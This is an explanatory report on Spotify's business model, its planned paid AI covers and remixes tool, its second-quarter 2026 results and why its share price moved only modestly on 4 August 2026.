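# Spotify's bet on paid AI music features and its share price in August 2026

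## How does Spotify make money, and why does it want more from each listener?

Spotify is an audio streaming service that started in Sweden in 2006 and now operates in 184 markets. It offers music, podcasts and, in some of those markets, audiobooks. During 2026 it has been preparing a covers and remixes tool, a paid extra that will let fans use AI to make new versions of songs whose artists have agreed. The tool had not launched by late November. On 4 August 2026, Spotify described its progress on the tool and reported 300 million paying subscribers and higher spending on AI. Its shares fell that day, though some early press reports greatly overstated the drop. Spotify's interest in the tool comes from how it makes money, starting with the listeners who use it for free.

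### Free listeners, subscribers and add-ons

Advertisers pay for Spotify's free tier, which lets people stream music and podcasts with some limits. Premium, the paid subscription, removes advertisements from music, lets listeners download songs, and includes a limited number of audiobook hours. Premium subscribers can also buy optional add-ons, which are priced separately. The most established is Audiobooks+, which provides more listening hours.

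Spotify measures its audience in monthly active users, meaning everyone, free or paying, who used the service at least once in a month. The figure for the third quarter of 2026 was 788 million, as Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Q3 2026*, reported for the music trade site Hypebot. Some 499 million people used the free tier and 306 million subscribed to Premium. (These add up to more than 788 million because Spotify also counts subscribers who paid but did not listen that month.)

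Subscribers bring in about 90% of Spotify's revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, Premium produced €4.487 billion and advertising €482 million. Revenue per user (ARPU), the average monthly subscription revenue for each Premium subscriber, was €4.89, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify hits 300m Premium subscribers in Q2, adding 7m* (2026). That is well below the price of an individual subscription in western Europe or the United States because the average includes family plans, student plans and countries with lower prices. Advertising brought in about €0.30 a month for each free user, so a typical free listener who starts to pay brings in roughly sixteen times as much revenue.

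This step from free user to subscriber is called conversion, and Spotify says in its annual report for 2025 (*Form 20-F*) that most of its subscribers arrive that way. Conversion varies widely by country. According to *Some Notes from Spotify's 2026 Investor Day* (2026), from MBI Deep Dives, an investment newsletter by a self-described Spotify bull, 60% of users in the United States and Canada pay, up from 32% a decade ago. The share is 44% in Brazil and still below 10% in India.

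### Where each euro goes

Of every €100 that Spotify took in during the third quarter of 2026, about €67 went on the direct cost of providing the service, mainly royalties to the owners of the music. The remaining €33 was gross profit, giving a gross margin (gross profit as a share of revenue) of 33.0%. Staff, marketing, product development and other running costs took about €19.50, which left about €13.50 of operating income, the profit before interest and tax. Operating income for the whole quarter was €672 million, according to *Spotify wächst, kommt aber unterm Strich nicht ans Vorjahr heran* (Schlinger, 2026) in the German trade magazine MusikWoche.

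Investors consider such results alongside the company's guidance, which is its forecast for the coming quarter. Spotify has forecast operating income of about €820 million on revenue of about €5.2 billion for the fourth quarter of 2026. A company's shares can fall even after record profits if its guidance is below what analysts expected.

Music accounts for most of the €67. In a recap of its May investor event, Spotify (2026) reported paying the music industry more than $11 billion in 2025, somewhat over half of its €17.2 billion revenue at that year's exchange rates. In outline, Spotify sets aside a share of its streaming revenue as a royalty pool and divides it among rights holders, mostly in proportion to streams, rather than paying a fixed price per play. Suppose the pool for one country in one month is €10 million and listeners there play 2 billion tracks. A record label with 100 million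 of those plays, or 5%, receives €500,000. If everyone listens twice as much the next month but pays the same, each play earns half as much and the label still receives €500,000, because the pool grows only when Spotify takes in more money.

Heavy listening therefore does not bankrupt Spotify, but growth in music does little for its gross margin, because when music revenue doubles, the royalty bill roughly doubles too. By contrast, a software company that doubles its customers can spread the same development cost over twice as many people. Spotify also cannot easily negotiate lower royalties. Its annual report lists as a risk that it has few content suppliers and that they can choose to cut off access.

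Spotify's gross margin has risen from 25% in 2022 to about 33%. Only about a third of the improvement came from the music business, according to Christian Luiga, Spotify's chief financial officer. The rest came from audiobooks and podcasts. Part of the music gain came from selling promotional tools to artists and labels, which earned four times as much gross profit in 2025 as in 2021. Advertising has helped less. The Desk's *Spotify reaches 300 million users during Q2* (2026) lists a second-quarter gross margin of 19.1% on advertising, against 34.9% on Premium.

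### The two rights in a song

Royalties go to two sets of owners because a recorded song carries two rights. The songwriters or their music publisher own the right to the composition, meaning the tune and the words. A record label or the artist usually owns the right to the recording, meaning one particular studio performance of the song.

Dolly Parton wrote "I Will Always Love You" and recorded it in the 1970s. Whitney Houston recorded her own version in 1992. The song is one composition with two recordings, so when somebody streams Houston's version, Spotify owes royalties to both the owner of her recording and the owners of Parton's composition.

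Houston's version is a cover, a new recording of an existing composition. It uses Parton's words and tune but none of the sound of her record. A remix alters an existing recording, for example by speeding it up, cutting it into pieces or setting the voice over a new beat. To release one, a producer needs permission for both the recording and the composition. A service that wants to offer covers and remixes therefore has to deal with both labels and publishers. This is why the agreements Spotify announced in May 2026 with Universal, the world's largest music company, included both Universal's record business and its publishing arm.

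### Why the standard subscription is not enough

Spotify has been raising prices, the simplest way to earn more from each subscriber. Revenue per user rose 7.4% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, excluding currency movements, and the company attributed the increase to higher prices. Subscriber numbers rose 9% over the same period, so price now contributes almost as much to Premium's growth as new customers do. Few people seem to have cancelled because of the higher prices. After a US price rise in January, Luiga told analysts that cancellations had brought "no surprises", according to a transcript from Intrinsic Alpha (2026).

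Spotify can raise its revenue per user only so far. MBI Deep Dives describes this ceiling as one of the long-standing arguments against the company, since rivals sell much the same music and a subscriber who resents the price can switch. Some of those rivals also have little need to raise their own prices when Spotify does. Apple, Alphabet and Amazon make money from other businesses, and Spotify warns in its annual report that competitors of that size can run a music service at little or no profit.

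Another weakness of a flat price is that the most devoted fan pays the same as someone who plays the occasional song in the car. Spotify's executives describe listening as following a power law, meaning that a small share of users accounts for a very large share of use. Their strategy is to leave the standard subscription roughly as it is and sell extras to the heaviest users.

Audiobooks are Spotify's model for earning more from each listener. Premium includes about 15 hours of audiobook listening a month. After introducing this allowance in its first 22 markets, Spotify saw that some subscribers hit the limit month after month, so it offered them more hours for more money. On its August results call, the company said that more than a million people now pay for this add-on, Audiobooks+, and that the add-on's yearly revenue has passed $100 million (transcript in StatementDog, *Spotify Technology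 S.A. (SPOT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026).

That is decent evidence that some subscribers will pay for an add-on on top of Premium. But Premium brings in more than €17 billion a year at the current rate, and Audiobooks+ brings in about half of one percent of that, which is too little to show yet that add-ons can change the company's finances.

AI gives Spotify another reason to charge by use. Gustav Söderström, one of its two chief executives, said on the call that software companies used to build a product once and spread the cost over ever more users. But every request to a generative AI feature adds a computing cost, so at a flat price the heaviest users would cost the most to serve without paying more. Spotify therefore plans to include a limited amount of AI in the free tier and Premium, and to sell more to those who want it.

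Spotify chose to sell a series of niche add-ons instead of the single "deluxe" subscription above Premium that many investors had expected. In *Spotify Investor Day 2026*, Jennel (2026), an analyst at the research firm Inderes, thinks this is the more sophisticated design because it sets no upper limit on what one listener might spend. Jennel also thinks it makes revenue per user much harder to forecast. Instead of estimating the price and number of buyers for one deluxe tier, analysts now have to make separate estimates for audiobooks, personal podcasts, fitness, and covers and remixes. Spotify also owes royalties on add-ons built on music, as artists and songwriters are to be paid from the covers and remixes tool.

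### The targets for 2030

At its Investor Day in New York on 21 May 2026, Spotify set out the results it expects from all this. The operating margin in the table is operating income as a share of revenue.

| | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue growth | 9.7% | 16% | Mid-teens, on average |
| Gross margin | 32% | 33.0% | 35% to 40% |
| Operating margin | 12.8% | 13.5% | Above 20% |

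The growth target excludes currency movements, while the two earlier growth figures include them. Spotify had expected exchange rates to add about two percentage points to third-quarter growth, so growth without that effect was probably closer to 14%.

Growth of 15% a year doubles revenue in five years, and new subscribers alone are unlikely to deliver that. Spotify has added more than 25 million subscribers in each of the past five years, but adding 25 million increases a base of 300 million by 8% and a base of 400 million by only 6%. If subscriber numbers rise 9% a year, revenue per user has to rise about 5.5% a year for total revenue to grow 15%, assuming that advertising revenue keeps pace. If subscriber growth slows to 6%, revenue per user has to rise about 8.5% a year, which is more than recent price rises have added.

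Axios' *Spotify bets on taste as differentiator in the AI era* reports that executives at the event said they expect revenue per user to become a more meaningful source of growth, through price changes, more clearly separated tiers and more add-ons. They also spoke of reaching a billion users by 2030 and, without giving a date, a billion subscribers. The subscriber goal is much further off, at more than three times the present number.

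Spotify has a mixed record of meeting such targets. MBI Deep Dives found that the company largely met its 2018 target for growth but missed the one for gross margin because of losses on podcasts. After 2022, it grew 18% a year, short of its goal of more than 20%, but beat its interim goals for both margins. Analysts are now somewhat more cautious than the company. The newsletter calculates that the new targets imply revenue of at least €34.6 billion in 2030, while the average forecast is €31.4 billion. Jennel forecasts growth of 13.3% a year and an operating margin of 19%, slightly below the targets, and saw no reason to change this forecast after the Investor Day.

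It is less clear how much of the improvement will come from higher prices and how much from add-ons. Estrada (2026) asked Luiga about this for Fortune in *Spotify is aiming for 1 billion users and 20% operating margins*, and Luiga described the method without giving a figure. Free listeners form a habit, some of them become subscribers, and Spotify then tries out new experiences and turns them into paid add-ons once it sees demand. Luiga said that reaching the top of the gross margin range depends on several things improving together, including advertising and high-margin add-ons. Luiga's example of a paid experience was the covers and remixes tool. Both free users and subscribers will be able to listen to the results, but making them will cost extra.

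## What did Spotify announce on 4 August 2026?

Eleven weeks after the Investor Day, Spotify published its second-quarter results and held a call with analysts. Most of the AI features its executives described were already available or had been announced before. The new information was the results, a third-quarter forecast, an account of how Spotify was restricting the free tier in some countries, and news that Merlin, which negotiates for independent record labels, had granted a licence for the still-unfinished covers and remixes tool.

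### The second-quarter results

Spotify (2026) reported 300 million Premium subscribers, up 9% from a year earlier, and 777 million monthly active users, up 12%. Revenue rose 14% to €4.8 billion. Operating income reached €655 million, up 61% according to The Desk. Gross margin was 33.4%, the highest in Spotify's history.

The Desk puts Premium revenue at €4.33 billion and advertising revenue at €446 million. (Figures of €4.487 billion and €482 million for the same quarter must be too high, because together they exceed Spotify's total revenue.)

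Spotify's new guidance was above analysts' estimates for revenue but below them for users and profit, Singh reported for Reuters in *Spotify's higher spending on marketing, AI features to hit profit*.

| | Second quarter, Spotify's forecast | Second quarter, result | Third quarter, Spotify's forecast | Third quarter, analysts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium subscribers | 299 million | 300 million | 305 million | About 305 million |
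| Monthly active users | 778 million | 777 million | 788 million | 793.6 million |
| Revenue | About €4.8 billion | €4.78 billion | About €5.0 billion | €4.93 billion |
| Operating income | €630 million | €655 million | €670 million | €677.8 million |

Spotify beat its own forecast for second-quarter operating income by €25 million, but much of the extra profit looks temporary. Luiga told analysts that €9 million came from lower-than-expected social charges, which are payroll taxes on employees' share awards and move with the share price. The other €16 million came from the higher gross margin, mainly because of the timing of Spotify's spending on growth. Canada's decision to cancel its digital services tax also provided a small one-off benefit.

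Luiga expected marketing and AI to add about €200 million to operating expenses over the full year, with the heaviest spending in the second and third quarters. Reuters put this spending in its headline, but according to StatementDog's transcript, Luiga reminded analysts that Spotify had already discussed the plan at its Investor Day.

### The AI features and their status

Norström, the other chief executive, said that about a quarter of active users use AI features "like DJ". That is more than 190 million people. Few of them could have used the newest features, which Spotify had released only as trials in a handful of countries.

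| Feature | Status on 4 August | Who could use it | First announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJ | Live | Listeners in more than 75 markets | 2023 |
| Prompted Playlists | Beta (a public trial) | Premium subscribers in selected countries | Before the May Investor Day |
| Talk to Spotify | Beta | Adult Premium subscribers in the US, Ireland and Sweden | 14 July 2026 |
| Personal Podcasts | Beta | Eligible Premium subscribers in the US | 21 May 2026 |
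| Studio by Spotify Labs | Research preview | Selected adult Premium subscribers with a Mac | 21 May 2026 |
| Covers and remixes tool | Planned | Nobody yet | October 2025, in outline |

DJ picks songs for a listener and introduces them in a synthetic voice. In August, Spotify announced four more languages for it: French, German, Italian and Brazilian Portuguese.

With Prompted Playlists, a subscriber describes the music they want, and Spotify builds a playlist from that and their listening history. The description can be as loose as a confident mood for Monday mornings. Spotify has since extended the feature to podcasts. *PODCAST PLAYLISTS, PERSONALIZED* explains that listeners can have a playlist refreshed daily or weekly, with a short note on why each episode is there. Norström said that about 14 million of the first 100 million people to receive Prompted Playlists were using the feature.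 A version for audiobooks was due within weeks.

Talk to Spotify is a chatbot inside the mobile app. The examples in Spotify's *Just Say the Word* include asking for unfamiliar artists, adding some Bad Bunny, and then narrowing the choice to recent songs. A subscriber can also ask when they first played a particular track. Android Authority's *Spotify is putting a conversational chatbot right inside its app* (2026) covered its release on 14 July, three weeks before the results. Söderström told analysts that the chatbot's answers about music, podcasts and books were better than those of any general chatbot, but he gave no test results. Spotify's announcement warns users that responses will not always be perfect.

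Personal Podcasts turns a user's written request into a short audio episode that only that user can hear, such as a daily summary of local news or a five-minute introduction to economics. Spotify (2026) said in May that users can add documents and links, choose a voice, and schedule new episodes. Premium includes a set number of credits each month, and subscribers can buy more. Each purchase pays for a fixed amount of computing, so a heavy user cannot run up costs that Spotify has not charged for. The extra credits appear to be the "onetime credit add-ons" that Söderström said Spotify had launched. If so, Spotify was already selling an AI add-on by August, although it gave no sales figures.

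Studio by Spotify Labs is a separate desktop app that makes the same kind of podcast from more personal material. With permission, it can use a subscriber's calendar, email and notes, for example to make an audio guide to a trip they have booked. It can also browse the web and run tasks on a schedule, though Spotify's *Meet Studio* notes that the computer has to stay on. When Spotify introduced the app in May, it warned that Studio could make mistakes and "act in unexpected ways".

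Söderström also described a less visible system, which Spotify calls its large taste model. Spotify builds it by further training an openly available language model on records of what Spotify listeners play, skip and save. The company had been using the model for about two months in Autoplay, which keeps music going after a listener's selection ends. The week before the call, it had also begun releasing Running Mode, which builds a playlist from a request such as "an 8-minute mile" and matches the beat to the runner's steps.

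### Turning free users into subscribers

Several of these features are available only with Premium, which gives free users a reason to subscribe and subscribers a reason to stay. Spotify is using concert tickets in the same way. Its Reserved feature holds two tickets for each of an artist's most dedicated fans before the general sale, if they have Premium. Spotify had reserved nearly 100,000 tickets in the United States since June. The analyst Rich Greenfield asked whether Reserved was leading more people to subscribe. Norström gave no figure and said the aim for now was to make Premium better value.

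Spotify is also making the free tier less appealing in some emerging markets, including India and Indonesia. Norström told Reuters that the changes included more advertising, new limits on free listening, a different sign-up process and an end to support for some older Android phones. The idea is that more free users will pay for Premium, while those who stay on the free tier will bring in more advertising revenue. Because some people would leave or never sign up, Spotify expected to add 11 million monthly active users in the third quarter, compared with 16 million in the second.

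Spotify had praised a different approach a few months earlier. In its first-quarter release, Spotify (2026) credited an improved free tier with getting people in the United States and other important markets to listen on more days each month. According to StatementDog's *Spotify Technology S.A. (SPOT) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2026), management said on the April call that the new free tier had also helped conversion more than Spotify had expected, but was reducing advertising margins in the short term.

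Both approaches can make sense if Spotify uses them at different stages. Norström says Spotify first has to attract a large free audience in a new country, and can then adjust the product so that more of those people pay. He compared the emerging markets with Latin America, where conversion also started very low. Brazil's rise to 44% somewhat supports this comparison. But MBI Deep Dives put India's conversion rate below 10%, and lower incomes or free alternatives could keep it well below Brazil's.

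Norström said the restrictions would take time to work and would not slow subscriber growth in the near term. Houghton reported 306 million subscribers for the third quarter, a million more than Spotify had forecast. That is consistent with Norström's statement about near-term growth, but a worldwide total doesn't show whether the restrictions persuaded anyone in India or Indonesia to pay.

### Selling more to people who already subscribe

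The covers and remixes tool, by contrast, is meant to increase what Spotify earns from existing customers, since only Premium subscribers will be able to buy it.

For example, suppose 3 million free users start paying the average €4.89 a month. Spotify's Premium revenue and number of subscribers both rise by about 1%, but revenue per user stays the same. If 3 million existing subscribers instead buy an add-on for €5 a month, a price made up for this example, Premium revenue again rises by about 1%, but the number of subscribers stays the same and revenue per user rises from €4.89 to €4.94.

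Conversion in countries with lower prices can reduce revenue per user. The Desk notes that changes in the mix of plans and countries offset part of the second quarter's price increases. An investor looking only at revenue per user could therefore mistake successful conversion in India for a weakness.

Some coverage treated the two plans as one. Gizmodo's *Spotify Execs Bet People Will Pay for AI-Generated Music* introduced AI-generated songs as part of an effort "to turn free users to paid", but later correctly described the tool as a paid add-on. A free user who wants to make a remix will have to buy Premium and then pay again for the tool. Some devoted fans may do that, but it is a much bigger step than subscribing to avoid advertisements.

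Spotify may still hope that the tool will make Premium more attractive. When an analyst asked how much more Spotify could earn from its subscribers, Norström listed covers and remixes among the interactive products that would improve Spotify's value for money. Personal Podcasts also serves both purposes, because the included credits are a reason to subscribe and the extra credits are an add-on.

### How the covers and remixes plan developed

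Spotify had been talking about AI versions of existing songs for almost a year. In October 2025 it said it would develop AI music products with the three major labels, Merlin and the music company Believe. Music Business Worldwide's *Merlin signs Spotify licensing deal for AI-powered ‘fan-made’ covers and remixes* (2026) points out that this was a statement of intent to license music, without binding agreements for the tool.

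Söderström gave investors a fuller explanation on the February 2026 results call. According to the trade publication Complete Music Update, he divided AI music into entirely new songs and "derivatives", meaning covers, remixes and other reworkings of existing music. He described derivatives as a chance for artists to earn more from songs they had already made, and said Spotify had the technology and was waiting for willing rights holders.

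On the next results call, on 28 April, analysts asked whether Spotify would launch a subscription tier for making music with AI, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify Co-CEOs outline AI ambitions and more on Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026). Söderström again argued for derivatives. He said complicated copyright questions had left existing artists out of the growth in AI music, and that Spotify was determined to solve the problem (Hypebot, 2026).

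Spotify turned the plan into a specific product at its Investor Day on 21 May, when it announced its licences from Universal. It also introduced Personal Podcasts, Studio and Reserved, along with an early version of what became Talk to Spotify, which let subscribers in the United States, Ireland and Sweden ask questions about a podcast while it played.

On 4 August, Spotify added the Merlin agreement, which lets artists on participating independent labels choose to take part. Sony, Warner and Believe had still not announced agreements for the tool. An analyst asked whether Spotify needed all three major labels to launch, and Söderström said it did not.

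Söderström was more cautious about the finances of the covers and remixes tool than some of the headlines suggested. In the opening remarks, Söderström said there was more work to do before launch and that "it will take time to scale into a material revenue driver". When an analyst later asked which products were most exciting, Söderström started with Reserved, the large taste model and SongDNA, a feature that shows the people and samples behind a song, and described the covers and remixes tool as a longer-term prospect that would need "a lot of work".

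Spotify planned next to release a research preview to a limited group of users, whose choices between remixes would help it improve the underlying AI model. It would then decide when to launch the full product. In the transcript, Söderström said the full launch would come "when it's ready", but Gizmodo applied those words to the preview. Spotify gave no date for either stage, and Norström declined to discuss the timing of any add-on.

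According to the transcript, Söderström said that fans would start making remixes during the preview, and he distinguished remixes by "real artists with real voices" from entirely artificial music. The Desk reported that he had told investors the AI tools would not let customers make their own music, but the transcript does not support this.

Söderström's explanation for the wait had changed since February, when he said Spotify had the technology but needed permission to use the songs. By August, Universal and Merlin had given Spotify permission to offer their participating artists' music, and Söderström was saying that the product itself needed more work. Both statements can be true, since a system that can produce a remix may still be far from one that people will pay to use. Together, they mean that signing the remaining labels would not have been enough to make the tool ready to sell.

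## Did the share price plunge, and what moved it?

Spotify's share price did not plunge. The shares closed at $478.17 in New York on 4 August, the day the company reported results, down 1.7% from $486.33 the day before, according to Investing.com's daily price record, *Spotify Technology SA (SPOT)*. This was an ordinary move. In the other 20 sessions between 13 July and 10 August, the shares rose or fell by an average of 2.0%, and on 11 of those days they moved more than on 4 August. The most likely reasons for the fall are Spotify's forecasts for profit and users, which were slightly below analysts' estimates. There is little sign that investors were reacting to the covers and remixes tool.

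### How the shares moved during the day

Spotify published its results before the New York market opened, so the first news stories could only describe premarket trading, when few shares change hands. Reuters' *Spotify forecasts profit and monthly active users below estimates, shares fall* reported a drop of about 4%. *Spotify Hits 300 Million Premium Subscribers in Q2* (Manfredi, 2026), published by the entertainment news site TheWrap, gave figures of over 4% and over 5%. The shares swung widely once regular trading began.

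| Point in the day | Share price | Change from the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| Before the market opened | | Down about 4% to 5% |
| Opening price | $466.95 | Down 4.0% |
| Lowest price | $462.00 | Down 5.0% |
| Highest price | $505.32 | Up 3.9% |
| Close | $478.17 | Down 1.7% |

When Singh updated the Reuters story, the shares had recovered from their low and were up 0.5%. A reporter could have accurately written that the shares were falling or rising, depending on the hour.

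Gizmodo first reported that the shares had closed 8% down, then corrected the figure to 1% on 5 August. The actual fall was 1.7%. Gizmodo did not say where the 8% had come from, and the shares were not down that much at any point in the regular session. Spotify has about 206 million shares, so the 1.7% fall reduced its market value by about $1.7 billion, compared with about $8 billion for an 8% fall.

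The fall looks somewhat worse compared with the rest of the market. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 1.79% to a record that day, according to CommBank's *Wall Street closes at record highs on AI earnings and Iran deal* (2026), so Spotify did about 3.5 percentage points worse than the index.

Spotify's shares also tend to move more than the market. Google Finance put their beta, a measure of this tendency, at 1.59 in September. A share with that beta would typically rise about 2.8% when the market rises 1.79%, so by this measure Spotify's return was about 4.5 percentage points lower than expected. But the index is an imperfect comparison for a music company that day. La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 8/4/2026* (2026) attributes the rally to strong company profits and cheaper oil, with the software company Palantir and the machinery maker Caterpillar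 among the leaders.

Investors traded 4.86 million Spotify shares on 4 August, more than twice the daily average for the month. The heavy trading and wide range of prices suggest that investors disagreed about the results. Some may also have sold in advance, since the shares had lost 7% over the two previous sessions. By 7 August the shares had more than recovered their results-day loss, and on 10 August they closed at $511.82.

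### Forecasts slightly below expectations

Spotify's second-quarter operating income beat the analysts' estimate of €639.2 million. The disappointments were mainly in its third-quarter guidance, and they were small. They look even smaller compared with the guidance Spotify gave on 28 April, when its shares fell 12%. The April estimates below come from MT Newswires' *Spotify Tops First-Quarter Profit Estimates; Premium Subscriber Growth, Outlook Disappoint* (2026) and, for operating income, TechCentral.ie's *Spotify shares plunge on stock market after weak profit outlook* (2026).

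| | Forecast given in April | Analysts' estimate | Gap | Forecast given in August | Analysts' estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income | €630 million | €684 million | −7.9% | €670 million | €677.8 million | −1.2% |
| Premium subscribers | 299 million | 300.4 million | −0.5% | 305 million | About 305 million | None |
| Monthly active users | 778 million | 774.8 million | +0.4% | 788 million | 793.6 million | −0.7% |
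| Revenue | €4.8 billion | €4.77 billion | +0.6% | €5.0 billion | €4.93 billion | +1.4% |

The August profit forecast was only €7.8 million below the estimate. Spotify had just beaten its own second-quarter forecast by three times that amount, so investors had some reason to treat the new one as cautious.

The user forecast was 5.6 million people short, which Spotify attributed to its new limits on the free tier in emerging markets. At the worldwide average of about €0.30 a month in advertising revenue per free user, the immediate loss is about €5 million a quarter, or 0.1% of Spotify's revenue. Free users in India probably bring in less. Investors care more about how many of the missing users might have become paying subscribers.

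Earnings per share, which is profit after interest and tax divided by the number of shares, missed by a wider margin. It came to €2.61, against an estimate of €2.80, and Manfredi linked the premarket fall to this miss as well as to the weak forecast. But we can infer little about the streaming business from the miss, because operating income was higher than analysts expected. The shortfall probably came from items such as gains and losses on financial investments, which companies add after calculating operating income. These items can vary widely between quarters. According to Google Finance, Spotify's profit before tax was €222 million higher than its operating income in the first quarter, but only €65 million higher in the second.

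April's results are another reason to doubt that the earnings miss mattered much. Spotify reported earnings per share 17% above the estimate, but its shares still had one of their worst days in years.

Singh began the updated Reuters story with the extra spending on marketing and AI. Investors had known the yearly total since May, but they may not have expected so much of it to fall in the third quarter.

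Some analysts saw little to react to in the results. DolphinResearch (2026), in *SPOT*, called the results mixed and broadly in line with expectations. It argued that Spotify had set out its plans in May and investors were now waiting to see it carry them out. It also considered the shares expensive at nearly 40 times yearly profit and said it would be more comfortable buying below 30 times.

Spotify expected its gross margin to fall by about 0.3 percentage points in the third quarter, and DolphinResearch thought this was partly because Spotify would be sharing revenue from AI covers with rights holders. That seems unlikely, because Spotify had no launch date for its covers and remixes tool and so had no sales to share, although it could have been paying some rights holders in advance.

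Google Finance lists nine analysts who updated their views on 4 or 5 August, and none changed their rating after the results. Four recommended buying the shares and five recommended holding them. Their price targets, which are forecasts of the share price in a year's time, ranged from $420 to $720. This disagreement may help explain why the price moved in both directions on the day.

### Larger moves on other results days

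Spotify's shares have often moved much more after results than they did in August.

| Results day | Change in the share price | Main news for investors |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2025 | Down 11.55% at the close | An unexpected net loss |
| 28 April 2026 | Down 12.43% at the close | Profit forecast 8% below estimates |
| 4 August 2026 | Down 1.68% at the close | Profit forecast 1% below estimates |
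| 22 October 2026 | Up 8% to 10% during the day | Profit forecast above estimates |

In one day in July 2025, Spotify's closing share price fell from $700.98 to $620.01, according to Twelve Data's *Historical data*. Houghton (2025) noted in *Spotify reports quarterly loss as users hit 696M, stock down 11%* that the Dow Jones index fell only 0.46% that day, so the general market explains almost none of the drop. Spotify had gained 8 million subscribers in the quarter, but it reported a net loss of about $100 million, partly because of payroll taxes on employees' share awards. It also told investors to expect no growth in revenue per user that year. Spotify had not yet announced any plan for AI covers and remixes.

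Reports of the April fall vary because many appeared while the market was still open. *Spotify Technology Stock Slips After Weak Outlook* (McCandless, 2026) reported that the shares were down 13.8% that morning and on course for their worst day since February 2022. About an hour later, MT Newswires reported a fall of 13.56%. Google Finance recorded a close of $434.20, down 12.43% from the day before, so figures of 13% or 14% are too high for the full day, though "plunge" is still a fair description.

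The October figures also come from reports made during the day, collected on Stock Analysis' *Spotify Technology S.A. (SPOT)*.

On all three 2026 results days in the table, the shares moved in the same direction as the gap between Spotify's profit forecast and the analysts' estimate, and the largest shortfall came with the largest fall. Three days are too few to establish a rule, especially since each set of results contained other news. But the pattern supports the simplest explanation of the fall on 4 August, that a slightly disappointing forecast slightly lowered the share price.

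### Were investors rejecting AI music?

The timing makes Spotify's AI music plans a weak explanation for the supposed 8% fall. Share prices respond mainly to new information, and Spotify had described the covers and remixes tool in detail on 21 May, after outlining the idea the previous October. Investors who disliked it had had more than ten weeks to sell. Some readers of the early coverage could easily have blamed the plans, because Gizmodo's article was mostly about them and ended with the supposed fall.

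Spotify's shares had not plunged by the close on 3 August. They were up 12% from the close on 28 April, and Spotify unveiled the tool between those dates. MarketBeat's *Spotify Technology (SPOT) Stock Price, News & Analysis* gives a range of $432.74 to $530.12 for the 50 trading days to 24 July, which include the Investor Day. The low is almost exactly the shares' closing price after the April results. Headlines from around the Investor Day attributed a rise in the shares to the new AI and music products. But Spotify also published its 2030 profit targets at the event, and those may have mattered more to investors.

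Two pieces of news about the tool came out on 4 August. The Merlin licence gave Spotify access to more artists, which should have pleased anyone who wanted the tool to succeed. Söderström's warning that the tool would take time to bring in significant revenue could have disappointed investors who were hoping for a quick launch. If they sold for that reason, they were reacting to the delay and not to the idea of AI music.

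On a Friday soon after the October results, the Financial Times reported that Spotify planned to launch the tool in early 2027. The shares rose 6% that morning to about $588, according to a headline on Stock Analysis. This news was about the tool alone, so the reaction is more informative than one on a results day, when investors are responding to many things at once. Some of the gain may have come from lingering enthusiasm about the results, and 6% is a large response to a launch date for a product with no announced price. But the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that shareholders object to AI music.

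Investors could also like AI music but dislike how much Spotify spends on AI. The AI spending that Reuters reported includes much more than the tool for covers and remixes, such as the chatbot and personal podcasts. A shareholder who sold on 4 August because of those costs might have had no opinion about remixes.

One day's share price cannot show what investors think of a single product. If they believed the tool made up 1% of Spotify's value and then halved their estimate of its worth, the shares would fall by 0.5%. That is a quarter of their average daily movement in the weeks around the results, so nobody could detect it from the price alone. The share price is an even poorer guide to whether artists will take part or listeners will pay, because investors had no sales figures to judge from in August.

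### Why the shares had fallen so far over the year

Although 4 August was a fairly quiet day, Spotify's shares had been doing badly for a year. They fell 48%, from a peak of $785.00 on 27 June 2025 to a low of $405.00 on 5 February 2026, according to Barchart. They then recovered some ground, but on the eve of the August results they were still 38% below the peak and 16% below their price at the end of 2025, which Stoculator gives as $580.71. The $8.16 they lost on 4 August was less than 3% of the total drop from the peak.

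The shares fell most steeply at the start of 2026, losing 30% in five weeks. Complete Music Update blamed pessimistic predictions about what AI would do to Spotify's business. Analysts asked at least ten questions about AI on the February results call. One analyst, from the bank Wells Fargo, asked Luiga what the market was missing, and Luiga replied that AI had been "hard to grasp for many people".

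One fear was that AI would make software so easy to produce that people would build their own apps instead of paying for other companies' products. Söderström told analysts that this would not happen with consumer services. When the internet arrived, he said, everyone expected to have their own web page, but people gathered on a few sites. He expected AI to similarly favour services that already had large audiences. The comparison is reasonable, but Spotify would benefit only if it remained one of those services.

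Another fear was that listeners might spend their time on AI music generators such as Suno or Udio, or that generated songs might flood Spotify itself. Söderström argued that a flood would help Spotify, because people need better recommendations when there is more music to choose from. He also said that Spotify was collecting data its rivals lacked on what millions of people mean by phrases such as "workout music". For an average American that is usually hip-hop, he said, while many Scandinavians prefer heavy metal.

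Figures from Deezer, a French streaming service, offer some support for Spotify's view. Deezer said in January that it was receiving more than 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about 39% of the music delivered to it. But up to 85% of the streams on those tracks were fraudulent, so despite the enormous growth in supply, there was little sign that Deezer's customers wanted to hear AI music. However, these figures do not cover people who make and play songs on Suno, the listeners Spotify would have most reason to worry about.

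Investors worried about Suno might well have welcomed the covers and remixes tool, since it would give Spotify a competing product. So the fear of AI that pushed the shares down in the winter is different from a dislike of Spotify's plans for AI music, and may even have made those plans more attractive.

AI was only one cause of the decline. The shares fell a combined $143 on two results days, in July 2025 and April 2026, after Spotify reported disappointing profits or forecasts. That is nearly half the difference between the peak and the August price, although the comparison is rough because the shares rallied in between.

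The shares had also started from a very high price. *Spotify Just Topped 300 Million Subscribers*, an article by Gian Estrada (2026) for the investment site TIKR, reports that they stood at $767.34 at the end of June 2025, above analysts' average target of $721.25. Analysts on average therefore already expected the price to fall. (Gian Estrada is not the Fortune reporter of the same surname.)

Estrada also cites a Reuters Breakingviews column from 5 August, which said Spotify's share price had gone from about 66 times forecast yearly earnings to 33 times in a year. The price itself had fallen by only about a quarter over the same period, so analysts' forecasts of Spotify's earnings must have risen by about half. Investors were paying about half as much for each euro of expected profit. Doubts about AI could have this effect, because they concern profits many years away, but so could a loss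 of enthusiasm for an expensive share.

Estrada attributes the decline to Spotify's guidance and quotes the August forecasts as evidence. April's guidance clearly caused some of the fall. But almost all of the fall happened before Spotify published the August forecasts, so they cannot explain it. The shares then rose to $543.62 on 31 August, 12% above their price on the day before the results. Spotify also added $1.5 billion to its share buyback programme that month, which may have contributed to the rise.

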